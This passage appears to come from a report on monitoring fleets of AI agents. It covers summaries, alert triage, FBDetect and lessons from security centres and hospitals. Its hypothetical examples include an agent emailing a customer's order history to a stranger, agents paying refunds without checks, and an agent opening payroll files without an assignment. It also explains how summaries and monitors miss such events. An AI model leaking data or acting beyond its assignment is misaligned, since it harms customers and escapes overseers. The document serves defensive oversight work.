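| **What changed** | 156 of 400 refunds had no order lookup (usual: 4 of 400) | Opened 3 payroll files (none in the previous 4 weeks) | Lookups in 55% of sessions (usual: 90%) |
| **Agents** | 30 support agents that pay refunds | 1 finance agent | 170 other support agents |
| **Likely cause** | Model update on Monday morning; 60 refund agents on the old version did not change | Unknown; the inventory shows no new assignment | Same model update |
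| **Evidence** | Links to all 156 sessions | Link to 1 session | Links to 20 random sessions without a lookup; all 20 already contained the order details |
| **Uncertainty** | Nobody has checked how many of the refunds were wrong | The owner may have given an assignment without recording it | Up to 14% of sessions without a lookup could still lack the details |
| **Review** | Now | Now | Later |

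Sixty agents are not measured. Of these, 25 have no connected logs, and 4 of those 25 make payments. The other 35 have run too few sessions for a baseline. Agents missing from the inventory are not covered.

**Random audit:** 40 sessions from agents without alerts, no serious errors found. The true rate could still be as high as 7%.

Software takes the counts from the tool logs, and a model drafts the likely cause. Because the cause is an inference, the page shows the evidence for it, which in this case is that similar agents on the old version behaved as usual.

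The list of unmeasured agents is just as important, because without it a reader would assume that the four payments agents with no logs are working normally.

### How a summary can omit a serious event

Suppose that on the same Monday, a support agent answers a question about a delivery and then emails the customer's order history to a stranger. The session summary reads, "The agent answered a delivery question and sent the order history by email." The report on the agent's 40 sessions reads, "Mostly delivery questions, all resolved." The fleet summary doesn't mention the agent. All three are accurate, but none of them shows the leak, because the session summary left out the recipient's address.

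Summaries can get a high completeness rating and still omit every serious event. If 5 of 1,000 sessions contain a serious event and the summaries omit all five, but the other 995 summaries are complete, the rating is 99.5%. Tamkin and colleagues found that when Clio's summaries left out part of a conversation, they usually kept the more harmful requests, which is somewhat reassuring. But an agent's serious mistakes often look like normal work. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was looking up the answer in old code, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report that described it. A refund without an order lookup is even easier to miss, because the only sign of the mistake is a step missing from the transcript.

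Citations wouldn't reveal the leaked order history, because they help a reviewer check statements in the summary, and this summary contains none about the address. They are more useful against false statements, especially if they point to exact words, as in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which attaches a quotation to each label. Even then, the reviewer has to check the interpretation as well as the source. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests how well models identify an agent's important decisions, found that better retrieval of evidence can coincide with a worse understanding of the decision.

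A random sample would probably miss the leak too, but reviewers can use one to estimate how often summaries leave out something important. If this happened in 2% of sessions, a sample of 300 would contain about six examples, which reviewers could find by comparing each summary with the full session.

A count computed outside the model would find the leak for certain if someone had written the right rule. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment shows why such a count is often better than a model's judgement. On the rule against emailing people whom the user hadn't mentioned, the model with ledgers had an AUC of 0.84, so it would rank about one in six pairs of violating and compliant sessions the wrong way round. The experiment determined which sessions broke the rule with a script that compared each recipient with the addresses in the user's messages. An organisation that can state a rule this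 precisely should run the script on every session instead of asking a model. Docent also lets users answer quantitative questions with database queries, according to Transluce's documentation.

Scripts can't determine whether an email was misleading, and they find only what somebody thought to count. The organisation relies on summaries for everything else, so it needs to know how much they leave out. It could run 100 sessions, each containing a known serious error, through the system and check which errors appear at each level of summary. If 90 appear in the session summaries but only 60 in the agent reports, most of the omissions occur in the agent reports, and the instructions for producing them need improvement. The test should include errors that look routine, or it will overestimate how many errors the summaries catch. It also has to measure false alarms, because otherwise a summariser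 that reports everything would pass.

### Private data

Summaries can expose private information to people without access to the sessions. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original interactions. Clio is instead designed to make its research output safe to share. It prompts the models to leave out private details, drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and uses another model to remove any cluster description that still contains private information.

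The evidence on whether these summaries protect privacy is mixed. For Anthropic's 2026 research programme, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters but failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats in *CLIOPATRA*. They showed that its summaries can leak private details and that automated privacy checks can miss major leaks. They argue that the Imperial College audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical.

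Strong privacy protection also makes summaries less useful for finding rare events. A minimum cluster size would remove the payroll case, which involves one agent and one session. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. Errors are also harder to detect when nobody can read the sessions. Anthropic found that some questions outside researchers used with the tool had worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on private ones.

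An organisation can handle this conflict by giving people different levels of access. Everyone who manages agents could see the counts and agent names in the fleet summary, but not quotations from sessions. The links would open only for reviewers with permission to see the data behind them. In the payroll case, the page would show that the agent opened three files, but only a reviewer cleared for payroll could see whose files they were.

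## Studies of people and software handling alerts

Rankings and summaries only help if reviewers respond well to the cases they receive. The evidence on this comes from hospitals, laboratory experiments and security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. None of these studies measured people reviewing many AI agents, but they are relevant because the people in them also had to find a few real problems among many harmless cases.

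People often use "alert fatigue" to mean any of four different problems, all of which occur in the running example. The model update produces 400 correct alerts, which is too many to read one by one. The daily test flags 18 agents, but 10 of them haven't changed, so too many of its alerts are false. The payroll alert is correct but has too little context for a reviewer to interpret without asking the owner. In the random audit, only 2 of 396 sessions contain a serious error, so a reviewer may stop paying attention.

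### How people respond to more alerts

The effect of alert volume is easiest to measure in hospitals, because their software records every alert and what the clinician did with it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). They received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

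Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% lower acceptance rate for each additional reminder per visit. A typical clinician, who gets 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 19% of them, acts on 0.62 per visit. If more reminders cause lower acceptance, adding one per visit would reduce the rate to about 14% and the number acted on to 0.57, so the extra reminder would do more harm than good.

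About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, the acceptance rate was 10% lower. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

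These comparisons are between clinicians, so they can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower rates. A clinician may also dismiss a repeated reminder because she has already considered it, not because of fatigue. The records don't show which reminders deserved a response. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of the reminders, which contradicts a simple overload explanation.

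Interviews suggest that the number of alerts is only part of the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff also blamed poor timing and alerts that didn't fit their role. One clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and immediately getting a prompt about resuscitation. Some said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A survey that asks reviewers how tired they are of alerts could therefore give a good result for a system whose alerts they ignore. An organisation should measure what reviewers do and how many real problems they find.

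### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said the team still has to look at every alert.

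Analysts in the interviews used "false positive" for two different things. One is a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened. The other is a *benign trigger*, a correct detection of something the organisation considers acceptable. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% that the analyst called false positives were benign triggers.

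Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. They classified 49% as benign triggers and at least 27% as attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and had nine security staff. If all nine had spent eight hours a day reading alerts, they would have had 2 to 11 seconds for each one.

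Reading every network alert would still not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in this period. The percentages come from one centre with an unusually open network, so they may be quite different elsewhere.

In a fleet, benign triggers could easily outnumber false alarms. All 200 support agents in the example changed, but for 170 of them the change is harmless. A reviewer who marks those 170 alerts as false positives would report an 85% false-positive rate, even though every alert reflected a real change. The team might then raise the test's threshold, which would also hide the 30 refund agents, because their order lookups fell by a similar amount.

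Reviewers should record whether each flagged agent was unchanged, changed harmlessly or changed harmfully. If many flagged agents are unchanged, the organisation needs a better test. If most of the changes are harmless, reviewers need better information about which changes to expect. For example, one analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that a flood of unusual network traffic had come from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the network team sitting next to them couldn't explain the traffic either.

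A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. The study in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) allows for this by showing operators various alarms and recording both their decisions and their explanations. An organisation that adjusts its alerts based on verdicts should also check some of the reasons behind them.

### Why people miss rare events

Most images that airport screeners and radiologists examine contain nothing dangerous. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how this affects accuracy in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10%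 of images contain one.

Part of the explanation is habit. People who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer sooner, sometimes before they have looked properly. Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

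Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. But these people were searching images for a known kind of object, while someone reviewing an agent's session reads for several minutes and judges whether a series of actions made sense. The effect probably occurs in this work too, but it may be larger or smaller.

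The effect would be strongest in random audits. In the earlier example, one in five high-scoring sessions had serious errors, but only one in 198 randomly sampled sessions did. If reviewers missed 40% of the errors in that sample, the true number of low-scoring sessions with serious errors would be about 330 instead of 200.

### Relying on advice from software

Software can also influence a reviewer by recommending a verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's own AI agent for checking suspicious emails. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but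 was not told about the AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave each analyst who saw its verdicts two wrong ones, labelling one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious. These analysts missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. The wrong "malicious" verdict had no significant effect, since both groups judged the harmless email malicious about half the time.

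The agent's advice also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw its verdicts cleared 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65% for analysts working without the agent. Suppose 100 analysts each judge 19 such emails and one malicious email that the agent has missed. They would catch 54 of the 100 malicious emails and raise 266 false alarms with the agent's verdicts, compared with 83 caught and 665 false alarms without them.

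In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no errors and closes every email it considers harmless, so people see only the rest. About 83% of the gain comes from this shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the factor falls to 3.1.

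Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it anyway. This saves time, but then nobody finds the attacks the agent missed. The same results also support having people check a random sample of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. They would raise more falsealarms but also catch many more of the attacks. Random audits of a fleet of agents should hide the software's verdict for the same reason.

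### How much automated triage misses

Copilot Guided Response, another Microsoft product, suggests verdicts on security incidents, which are groups of related alerts. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) explains how it works. Its triage model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, although the wider product also uses language models.

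1. Every week, the system trains on past incidents that customers' analysts have graded as real threats, false positives or benign positives (correct but harmless detections).
2. Every 15 minutes, it collects the new alerts and combines those that belong to the same incident. It records which rules raised them, how severe they are and which organisation they concern.
3. The random forest predicts a grade. The system shows this grade only if its confidence is above a threshold, chosen so that about 90% of the grades it shows are correct.
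4. The system also looks for up to five similar incidents from the past 180 days and may suggest an action, such as isolating a computer. The analyst decides what to do.

The system suggests a grade for 41% of incidents. In a test on one region's incidents, the model misgraded 220 of the 1,149 real threats, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib call it rare for the model to grade a real threat as harmless because this happened in only 2.4% of all the incidents in that test, most of which weren't threats. The test includes low-confidence grades that the product would not show, so customers should see fewer of these errors. But the test treats grades from customers' analysts as correct, so it can't detect mistakes the model learned from those analysts.

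Four works test language models on similar decisions. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They compared their own way of organising the model's work with five common ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the systems of a large technology company under 26 types of attack. *CT0* (2026) used a trained model to choose which quarter of 47,064 groups of alerts people should review. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on small sets, including one of 35 alerts with five attacks.

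| System | Work saved | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common approaches | 86–92% of alerts closed | 40–70% of attack alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | 82% of alerts closed | 3% of attack alerts |
| Canale, model alone | 90% of false positives removed | 31–44% of the attacks it saw |
| Canale, model with fixed limits | False positives cut from 17.8 to 5.8 a day | None in three simulations, 4 in three more |
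| *CT0*, trained model | About 75% of groups unread | 94% of attack groups |
| *CT0*, ranking by alert counts | About 75% of groups unread | 58% of attack groups |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 31 of 35 alerts closed | 1 of 5 attacks |

The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. GPT-5 judged 97% of the 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the five attacks. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

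In Tsegai and colleagues' records of each investigation, models using one common approach dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when their log searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. They treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that the alert was harmless. Having the model review its own decision made the results worse. With one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

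In the new design, one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough. This design cut the miss rate to 3%. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, did almost as well in the same arrangement, which suggests the procedure matters more than the model.

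Still, the test was easier than it looks. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only those two types would have missed 2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Someone would have had to choose the types in advance, but the result is still little evidence of how the new design would handle subtler attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for benchmarks that represent real production systems.

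The result for *CT0* is worse than chance, because a random quarter of the groups would have contained about a quarter of the attack groups. The model was given only the alert types and rough counts. An organisation should therefore compare any automated triage with a simple ranking and with a random selection before relying on it.

In Canale's safer version, a fixed policy limits what the language model may decide. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to people, and the model can close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached people regardless of the model's output. The limits can't help with attacks that the earlier stages never detect. The full system found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

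Canale also compared automatic containment with human review of every alert. The automatic version contained 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes, and required 6 reviews a day. Human review contained 32 attacks, but typically took 29 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. All these results come from one author's simulation, in which attacks were far more common than in a real organisation, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

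For an agent fleet, these results support using software to sort cases and close the ones with little at stake. They support letting it close cases that could involve a serious loss only if people regularly check a sample of what it closes.

### Evidence for the remedies

Grouping related alerts has the most direct support. Yang and colleagues counted about 1,100 alerts from one attack at the supercomputing centre. Nearly all came from one compromised server, and 1,069 were of the same type. A single case could have replaced them all. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) argues that grouping can also reveal problems that no single alert shows. In Canale's simulation, linking signals about connected people, devices and services increased the share of multi-system attacks found from 62% to 81%, with the same limit of ten false positives a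 day. However, the links also spread the evidence across files, and reviewers had to open an average of 4.3 for each detected attack. Neither study measured whether people made better decisions with grouped alerts.

Suppressing alerts that are usually harmless can save even more work, but it hides some real attacks. Canale's basic rules raised 4,310 false positives a day. The software then learned which rules fired on harmless activity for each person or machine and suppressed those combinations. This left 62 false positives a day, but the share of attacks found fell from 69% to 60%.

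An expiry date should limit this loss, because someone then has to decide again whether the alert is still harmless. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested expiry dates. Suppression should also be as narrow as possible. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer that sold a kind of table called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm about a database attack, but the team couldn't switch off the whole rule. In the fleet example, the organisation could suppress the alert about fewer order lookups only for the 170 harmless agents, and only until their next model update.

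The evidence for adding context to alerts varies with the kind of context. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed considered knowledge of the organisation vital for judging an alarm. In Bono's trial, though, the context included a verdict, and analysts missed more attacks when that verdict was wrong. It therefore seems safer to give reviewers facts, such as a recent update or a recorded assignment, and let them reach their own conclusion. No study here directly compared context with and without a verdict.

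Only indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers. If mind wandering causes many of the misses, shorter turns at random audits might help. But Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to new reminders over time, and rotated reviewers need time to learn what is normal for an agent. An organisation could rotate people between audits and ranked cases within the same department so that they keep this knowledge.

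Hospitals have tried other remedies, such as sorting alerts into tiers and requiring clinicians to give a reason when they override a serious one. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), these have shown promise only in single-site studies.

Researchers have tested planted cases more thoroughly, with disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short periods with many targets and tell participants whether their answers were right, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

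Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring how much reviewers miss than for improving their work. The organisation should spread them thinly over many sessions. If they are frequent, reviewers will expect to find something and look harder than usual, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

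## Records of long-running monitoring: software services and hospitals

Most of the experiments so far tested only one part of a monitoring system, often on artificial data. Two organisations have run complete systems for years. Meta, the company behind Facebook, monitors its software for changes that waste computing power. England's healthcare regulator monitored hospitals for signs of poor care so that it could inspect the worst ones first. Neither system covered AI agents, but both had to pick out a few real problems from far more measurements than people could check. Meta reports that its system works well, but outside researchers found that the regulator's hospital scores hardly predicted what inspectors would find.

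### Small changes in 800,000 measurements

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system of the same name after seven years of use. The system follows about 800,000 time series (measurements repeated over time) from hundreds of services. It looks for *regressions*, which are changes in code or settings that make software slower or more expensive to run. It can detect regressions that add as little as 0.005% to a service's use of processor time. Meta's serverless platform has about 80 regressions a year between 0.005% and 0.01%, which together would waste about 4,000 servers.

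A change of 0.005% is invisible in the processor use of a whole service, so FBDetect measures each function (a named piece of a program) separately. It regularly records which functions each server is running. If a function appears in 8 of 100 samples, it uses about 8% of the processor time. For a function that uses only 0.1%, an increase of 0.005 percentage points is a 5% rise, which is much easier to see. The smallest change the system can detect is proportional to

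√(σ² / n)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement and n the number of samples. According to Yoon and colleagues, FBDetect's methods cut the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Without this reduction, it would take weeks to years to collect enough samples, even at Meta.

Narrow measurements should help with agents too. In the example fleet summary, refunds without an order lookup rose from 4 to 156 out of 400. Measured across all 8,000 daily sessions of the updated agents, the same increase is less than two percentage points.

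Agents produce far fewer samples than large software services do. FrontFaaS, Meta's platform for PHP code, runs on more than half a million servers and takes one sample per server per minute, or about 120 million samples in four hours. An agent has perhaps 40 sessions a day. If it normally escalates 5% of them, chance alone typically moves its daily rate by 3.4 percentage points either way. For 1,000 such agents combined, chance typically moves the rate by 0.11 points. An organisation can therefore detect small changes only in large groups of agents or over long periods.

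FBDetect divides each time series into three windows. The historical window is the baseline. The system searches for changes in the analysis window, and then uses the extended window to check whether a change lasted. Each service can have several settings at once:

| Setting | Smallest change detected | Runs every | Historical window | Analysis window | Extended window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
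| FrontFaaS, fast | 3% | 30 minutes | 10 days | 3 hours | None |
| FrontFaaS, slow | 0.005% | 2 hours | 10 days | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Invoicer, a billing service | 0.5% | 12 hours | 14 days | 1 day | 1 day |

An agent fleet could use the same combination of fast and slow settings, but with longer windows. Four hours of an agent's work may contain only six or seven sessions, so a fast check on a single agent would catch only drastic changes, such as the payments agent's jump from 2% to 40% errors. Invoicer has a similar problem because it runs on just 16 servers. Meta solved this by sampling each server every second. An agent provides at most one sample per session, but an organisation can add test tasks of its own.

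### Temporary changes and shifted costs

FBDetect first uses a CUSUM-based method to search for points where the average of a series changes. In one month, this search produced almost four million candidates for FrontFaaS alone. The following table shows how many remained after each later step, calculated from the ratios that Yoon and colleagues report.

| Step | What it removes | Candidates left |
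|---|---|---|
| Search for changes | | 3,960,000 |
| Went-away filter | Changes that disappear on their own | 10,800 |
| Seasonality filter | Regular cycles | 8,500 |
| Size threshold | Changes below the setting's limit | 5,100 |
| Merging repeats | The same change in overlapping windows | 4,600 |
| First grouping | Related changes in the same kind of measurement | 1,100 |
| Cost-shift filter | Costs that only moved between functions | 650 |
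| Second grouping | Related changes across measurements and windows | 210 |

A separate search for gradual changes added about a dozen reports. Yoon and colleagues put the month's total at 217, or about seven a day, which a small team could review. The quick filters run first, so the slower ones have fewer candidates to process.

Most of the reduction comes from the went-away filter. Server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic cause changes that last from seconds to hours. Yoon and colleagues write that typical change-point algorithms would have a 99.7% false positive rate in this environment, meaning that 99.7% of detected changes would be false, not that 99.7% of unchanged series would raise an alarm. This is also the share of candidates that their own filter removed, so the figure assumes that the filter classified them correctly.

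Meta needed three attempts to build this filter. The first version looked for a later change in the opposite direction, but a brief dip after a real regression could cause an error. The second checked whether the values were falling back to their historical level, but it failed if the historical window contained an old spike. The current version also divides the range of values into 20 bands and checks whether the values after the change fall into bands that were common before it. If most of them don't, it treats the change as new, regardless of any old spike.

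An organisation should use such a filter on its agents only for measurements like cost and speed, where a temporary change does little harm. A slow function that recovers after three hours has wasted three hours of processor time. But an agent that emails customer records to strangers for three hours has done permanent damage even if it then stops, so a data leak or a forbidden transfer should raise an alert immediately.

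When a developer moves code from function A to function B, B's processor use rises and A's falls by the same amount. To catch these cases, the cost-shift filter adds up the processor use of a group of related functions, such as all those that call B, and drops the candidate if the total has hardly changed. It ignores groups that are too large, because ordinary variation in a group that uses 20% of the processor time would hide a change of 0.005%. Across the evaluated workloads, the filter removed 34% of the candidates that reached it.

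Work also moves between agents. If a new routing rule sends all complaints to ten specialised agents, their escalations will rise while everyone else's fall, and an unchanged total will show that nothing else has changed. But an unchanged total is less reassuring for agents than it is at Meta, where it doesn't matter which function uses the processor. If payments move from an agent that needs approval for large transfers to one that doesn't, the number of payments stays the same but the risk rises. The organisation should use totals to explain an alert, but close the alert only if the agents that took over the work have the same controls.

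### Grouping reports and finding the cause

One code change can affect hundreds of measurements, because a slow function also slows every function that calls it. Comparing every pair of candidates would take a lot of computation, since the 400 alerts in the model-update example form 79,800 pairs. FBDetect therefore starts with a *self-organising map*, a method that places similar items near each other on a grid without comparing every pair. Similarity depends on the shape of each time series, the names of the function and the measurement, and the recent code changes that might have caused the regression. Under the paper's rule for grid size, 400 alerts would go onto a grid of 25 cells.

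From each group, FBDetect shows developers the candidate with the highest score:

0.6 × absolute change + 0.2 × relative change + 0.1 × (1 − popularity) + 0.1 × possible cause found

Popularity is the probability that the function appears in a random sample, and the last term counts only if the system has found a possible cause. A slower step then compares each remaining candidate with existing groups, including those from earlier windows. It merges a candidate with a group if, for example, their time series rise together or their functions appear in the same samples.

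For agents, the grouping would use the model version, instructions, tools, kind of task and starting time, most of which an inventory contains. The scoring rule would have to rank alerts by possible loss instead of the size of the change. Otherwise, in a group with 170 harmless alerts and one about payroll files, a harmless one would probably appear first. Yoon and colleagues found one duplicate that the grouping had failed to merge, but they don't report how many unrelated regressions it merged by mistake, and in a fleet those mistaken merges would be more dangerous than missed duplicates.

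To find the cause, FBDetect lists the code and configuration changes that went live just before the regression and ranks them by three kinds of evidence. The first is how much of the regression involves the functions that a change edited. In the paper's example, a function's share of processor time rises from 9% to 14%. Samples that also include the functions edited in one code change account for four of the five added points, so that change explains 80% of the regression. FBDetect also compares the wording of the regression report with the description of each code change, and checks which settings changed at the same time as the measurement.

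The same calculation would work for the refund agents. If unchecked refunds across all 90 refund agents rose by 160 a day, and 152 of the extra refunds came from the 30 agents on the new model, the update would account for 95% of the rise. Any other change made to the same 30 agents that morning would get the same score, so the organisation should avoid making several changes to the same group at once.

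FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions. In 71 cases, developers confirmed that the real cause was among its top three suggestions. They found only six more causes by hand. Yoon and colleagues also examined 61 real regressions for which the system had not identified a cause:

- 28 had no single cause, usually because a new feature used more processor time, as expected.
- 17 were failures of the method, which had ranked the right change too low or discarded it.
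- 11 came from changes that nobody had connected to FBDetect.
- 5 came from failures in production, with no code or configuration change behind them.

The 11 unconnected changes are the most relevant to agents, because a provider's unannounced model update, an altered outside tool or a mistaken note in an agent's memory would also be missing from the organisation's list of changes.

### How accurate the reports are

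Developers confirmed 49 of the 217 reports as real and 21 as false, so 30% of the 70 reports with a clear verdict were false. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether a regression had existed, and did nothing about the remaining 24. The share of reports that were real regressions could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 90%, although Yoon and colleagues found signs that many of the resolved cases were real. Of the 21 false reports, 15 were shifted costs that the filter had missed.

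An organisation that wants to learn from its reviewers' verdicts should avoid a "resolved" button that can mean either that the fault was repaired or that the ticket was closed.

The number of missed regressions is harder to determine. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect detected two of them, but developers didn't act in time. The third involved a measurement that its developer had never connected to FBDetect, and the fourth had nothing to do with code or settings. Across all of Meta, a search of three years of incidents found one that FBDetect had wrongly filtered out, mistaking it for resource use that had only moved from one part of the code to another. In that incident, a large service failed on 0.015% of requests. These records include only misses serious enough for people to notice, so they give little information about small ones.

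Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, an older system from Yahoo. When they limited EGADS to a tolerable number of false alarms, its best algorithm missed 84% of 76 real regressions, but all 76 came from FBDetect's reports, so FBDetect could not have missed any of them. In the same test, FBDetect wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the series without a regression. Because real regressions are so rare, 31 of its 107 reports were still false.

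Meta also tests changes before release. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which replays recorded requests to the old and new versions of a service on similar machines. ServiceLab covers more than half of all code changes, and FBDetect is the final check for regressions it misses. During a test, the new version can read from live services, but developers can redirect anything it writes to a test database. An organisation could test a model update the same way, by replaying last week's support requests and sending the refunds to a test account. The replay would probably have exposed the unchecked refunds before any customer received one.

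### Using AI to investigate regressions

Once detection worked, engineers' time became the bottleneck. In April 2026, Meta described how it uses AI agents to investigate regressions. FBDetect still finds the responsible code change mainly with its older methods. A coding agent then looks up the affected functions and the lines that changed, applies written advice from experienced engineers, and drafts a fix. For example, if extra logging caused the regression, the advice is to log fewer of the events. The agent sends its draft to the engineer who made the original change for review.

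According to Meta, automated diagnosis can cut about 10 hours of investigation to about 30 minutes, and FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week across the company. Developers used to either undo the responsible change, which slowed their work, or ignore the regression, which wasted servers. Meta gives no figures for how many diagnoses were wrong or how many drafts the authors accepted, so its account supports a claim about speed but not accuracy.

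The approach is fairly safe at Meta because engineers can measure whether processor use falls after the correction. A corrected instruction for a support agent is harder to check. The organisation could check whether order lookups return to normal, but the new wording might also make the agent refuse legitimate refunds. The person who made the original change has the right knowledge to review the draft, but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. For agents that handle money or private data, a second reviewer should see the evidence before the AI's explanation, because analysts in Bono's trial missed more attacks when they saw a wrong verdict.

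### Hospital surveillance in England

The Healthcare Commission, and from 2009 its successor, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), regulated the organisations that run England's public hospitals, called trusts. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, explain the statistics that the two bodies used. Infection counts, survey answers and waiting times have different units, so the regulators converted each into a Z-score:

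z = (y − t) / s

Here y is the trust's result, t is the standard or national average, and s is the standard deviation expected from chance alone for a trust that exactly meets the standard. A score of 3 means the result is three standard deviations worse than t.

With enough data, this formula flags almost every hospital trust, because even good trusts differ slightly in their patients and methods. Statisticians call this excess variation *overdispersion*. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend dividing by √(s² + τ²) instead of s, where τ is the normal spread between trusts. They estimate τ after pulling the most extreme scores closer to the rest, so that unusual trusts don't inflate it.

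The correction matters just as much for agents. Suppose support agents escalate 5% of sessions on average, and one agent has escalated 6% of its last 4,000 sessions. Chance alone would typically move its rate by 0.34 points, so its Z-score is 2.9, which looks alarming. If healthy agents normally differ by about one point, correcting for that variation lowers the score to 0.9.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also compare each trust with its own past and with other trusts. An organisation should compare its agents in both ways, because comparing an agent only with its own past can miss one that has behaved badly since its first day.

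From 2005, the Healthcare Commission used these scores to choose which trusts to inspect. Each trust declared whether it met a set of standards, and analysts looked for declarations that the data contradicted. Inspectors visited the 10% of trusts with the most suspicious declarations, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006, they found a standard unmet in 26% of checks at the trusts chosen for suspicious declarations and 13% of checks at the randomly chosen ones.

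This looks like a twofold improvement over chance, but the statistician Sheila Bird pointed out in published comments on the paper that inspectors checked only 5 of 44 standards at each trust. They chose the most suspicious standards at high-risk trusts and chose at random at the others, so some of the difference may come from choosing the right standards rather than the right trusts. When an organisation compares its ranked reviews with its random audits, reviewers should look for the same faults in both.

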